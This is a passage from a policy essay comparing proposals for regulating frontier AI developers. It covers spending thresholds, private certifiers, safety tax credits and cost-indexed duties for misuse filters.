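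Amodei rejects a general pause but wants the law to control how fast AI capabilities advance. Twelve days earlier, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, had complained that nobody knew what such "pacing" would mean. According to Parekh's summary (2026), in *AI*, Amodei proposes that an agency block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train. The proposal could also cover cases where the best available safeguards are inadequate, because a developer would have to meet the required level of safety or stop, however much it had spent.

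OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, by contrast, did not let the evaluator block a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under such a system a developer hardly needs a cost clause, since it can release the model whatever the evaluator finds.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful company would shape the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs but companies making small custom models can't. The arithmetic partly supports this argument. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the developer with $30 billion but 8 percent for the company with $250 million.

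But Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, would have exempted most small companies. It covered only developers that had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). ARI's threshold is lower, at $100 million spent on training in the past year, so Sacks's objection applies more strongly to ARI's proposal. Both proposals also set a minimum amount of computation, which most custom models would not reach.

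In August Sacks had made a different objection, that a "DMV for AI" would create long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune (2026)). A deadline for the agency's decisions would shorten the queues. Amodei would address competition with China by restricting its access to advanced chips and American data centres, which might preserve the American lead but would not make Chinese developers adopt the same safeguards.

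Amodei acknowledged the accusation of capture in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). A rule that benefits Anthropic may still be a good rule, but because of that benefit, legislators should not simply accept Anthropic's thresholds. Noah makes a similar point from the other political side in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), favouring regulation but not leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

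Exempting small companies also becomes riskier with time. Ball expects an expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. A model that costs $100 million to train today might then cost $10 million, and a new company could build an equally dangerous one and stay far below ARI's spending threshold. ARI wants the regulator to review the computation threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do, but these changes would help only if the spending threshold changed too.

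### Private certifiers and tax credits

Ball would give private organisations a larger role. A developer could choose to have a government-authorised certifier confirm that it met a heightened standard of care, and in return victims could not sue it over customers' misuse of its models. Several certifiers would compete, partly on cost. Ball thinks they would adapt faster than a central regulator and proposes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers.

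Certifiers can demand only so much because the scheme is voluntary. A developer won't pay more for certification than it expects to gain, and much of that gain is legal protection. The hypothetical developer has a 0.10 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion harm but could pay no more than $50 billion, so its expected damages are $50 million a year. Even if all of that came from customers' misuse, the developer would not accept a standard that included the $300 million measure for the legal protection alone.

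Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI to telephones and electricity, whose suppliers are not liable for what criminals do with them. The comparison is weak where misuse filters exist. A telephone company does not listen to every call for signs of fraud, but AI developers already screen requests for dangerous content.

ARI would use private verifiers without letting them lower the standard. At first the government would examine every developer. Later, if enough good verifiers existed, each developer would choose one and the government would assign another. Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The government would always decide for itself whether a safety framework was adequate, so competition between verifiers could make the checks cheaper but should not weaken the required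 safeguards.

Arbel would rather reward safety than require it, at least while Congress is reluctant to regulate. Arbel's proposals include tax credits for safety research, preference in government purchasing and a presidential medal. The credits are modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used a tax credit to encourage drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel sees the same need to redirect spending at AI companies, noting that OpenAI promised a safety team 20 percent of its computing power but gave it only 1 or 2 percent.

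However, a credit might have to be very large. The $50 million measure in the earlier example saved the developer only $10 million in expected damages, so a credit would have to cover more than 80 percent of the cost for the developer to gain by adopting the measure. If the developer also counted the market value it would lose in a catastrophe, the measure would be worth $40 million to it, and a credit of just over 20 percent would be enough.

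Arbel accepts that safety research can be hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable, but thinks companies would have little reason to divert a modest subsidy. However, a company could collect the credit without diverting anything or becoming any safer, by relabeling work it was already doing. Arbel proposes audits to prevent this. The least careful developer could still decline the money, and Arbel concedes that incentives alone may not persuade every company.

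### Duties that grow as measures become cheaper

Under ARI's review cycle, the regulator could raise standards as safety measures became cheaper, but it would not have to. A legislator could make the change automatic by writing a cost limit into the duty. For example, the law might require any effective misuse filter that adds no more than 2 percent to the computing needed to run a model. Under that rule, Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers would have been optional in early 2025, but the January 2026 version, which adds about 1 percent, would have become compulsory without a new law or hearing.

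The price rule would favour developers while a measure was new and expensive, and the public once it became cheap. It would work badly as the whole standard because it ignores benefits. A filter that prevented a catastrophe but added 5 percent to costs would remain optional until someone made it cheaper, and developers that disliked the filter would have no reason to do so. The rule is therefore safer as an addition to a minimum standard than as a replacement for one. The regulator would also have to use the lowest cost that any developer had achieved, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty by running the filter inefficiently.

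Exemptions could end in the same way. Suppose a developer is excused from a measure because it would cost $300 million, and six months later a rival achieves the same protection for $90 million. The statute could then end the exemption after a short period for installation, before the twelve months run out. The rival would have a reason to report its cost, because that would make a competitor pay for a safeguard the rival had already bought.
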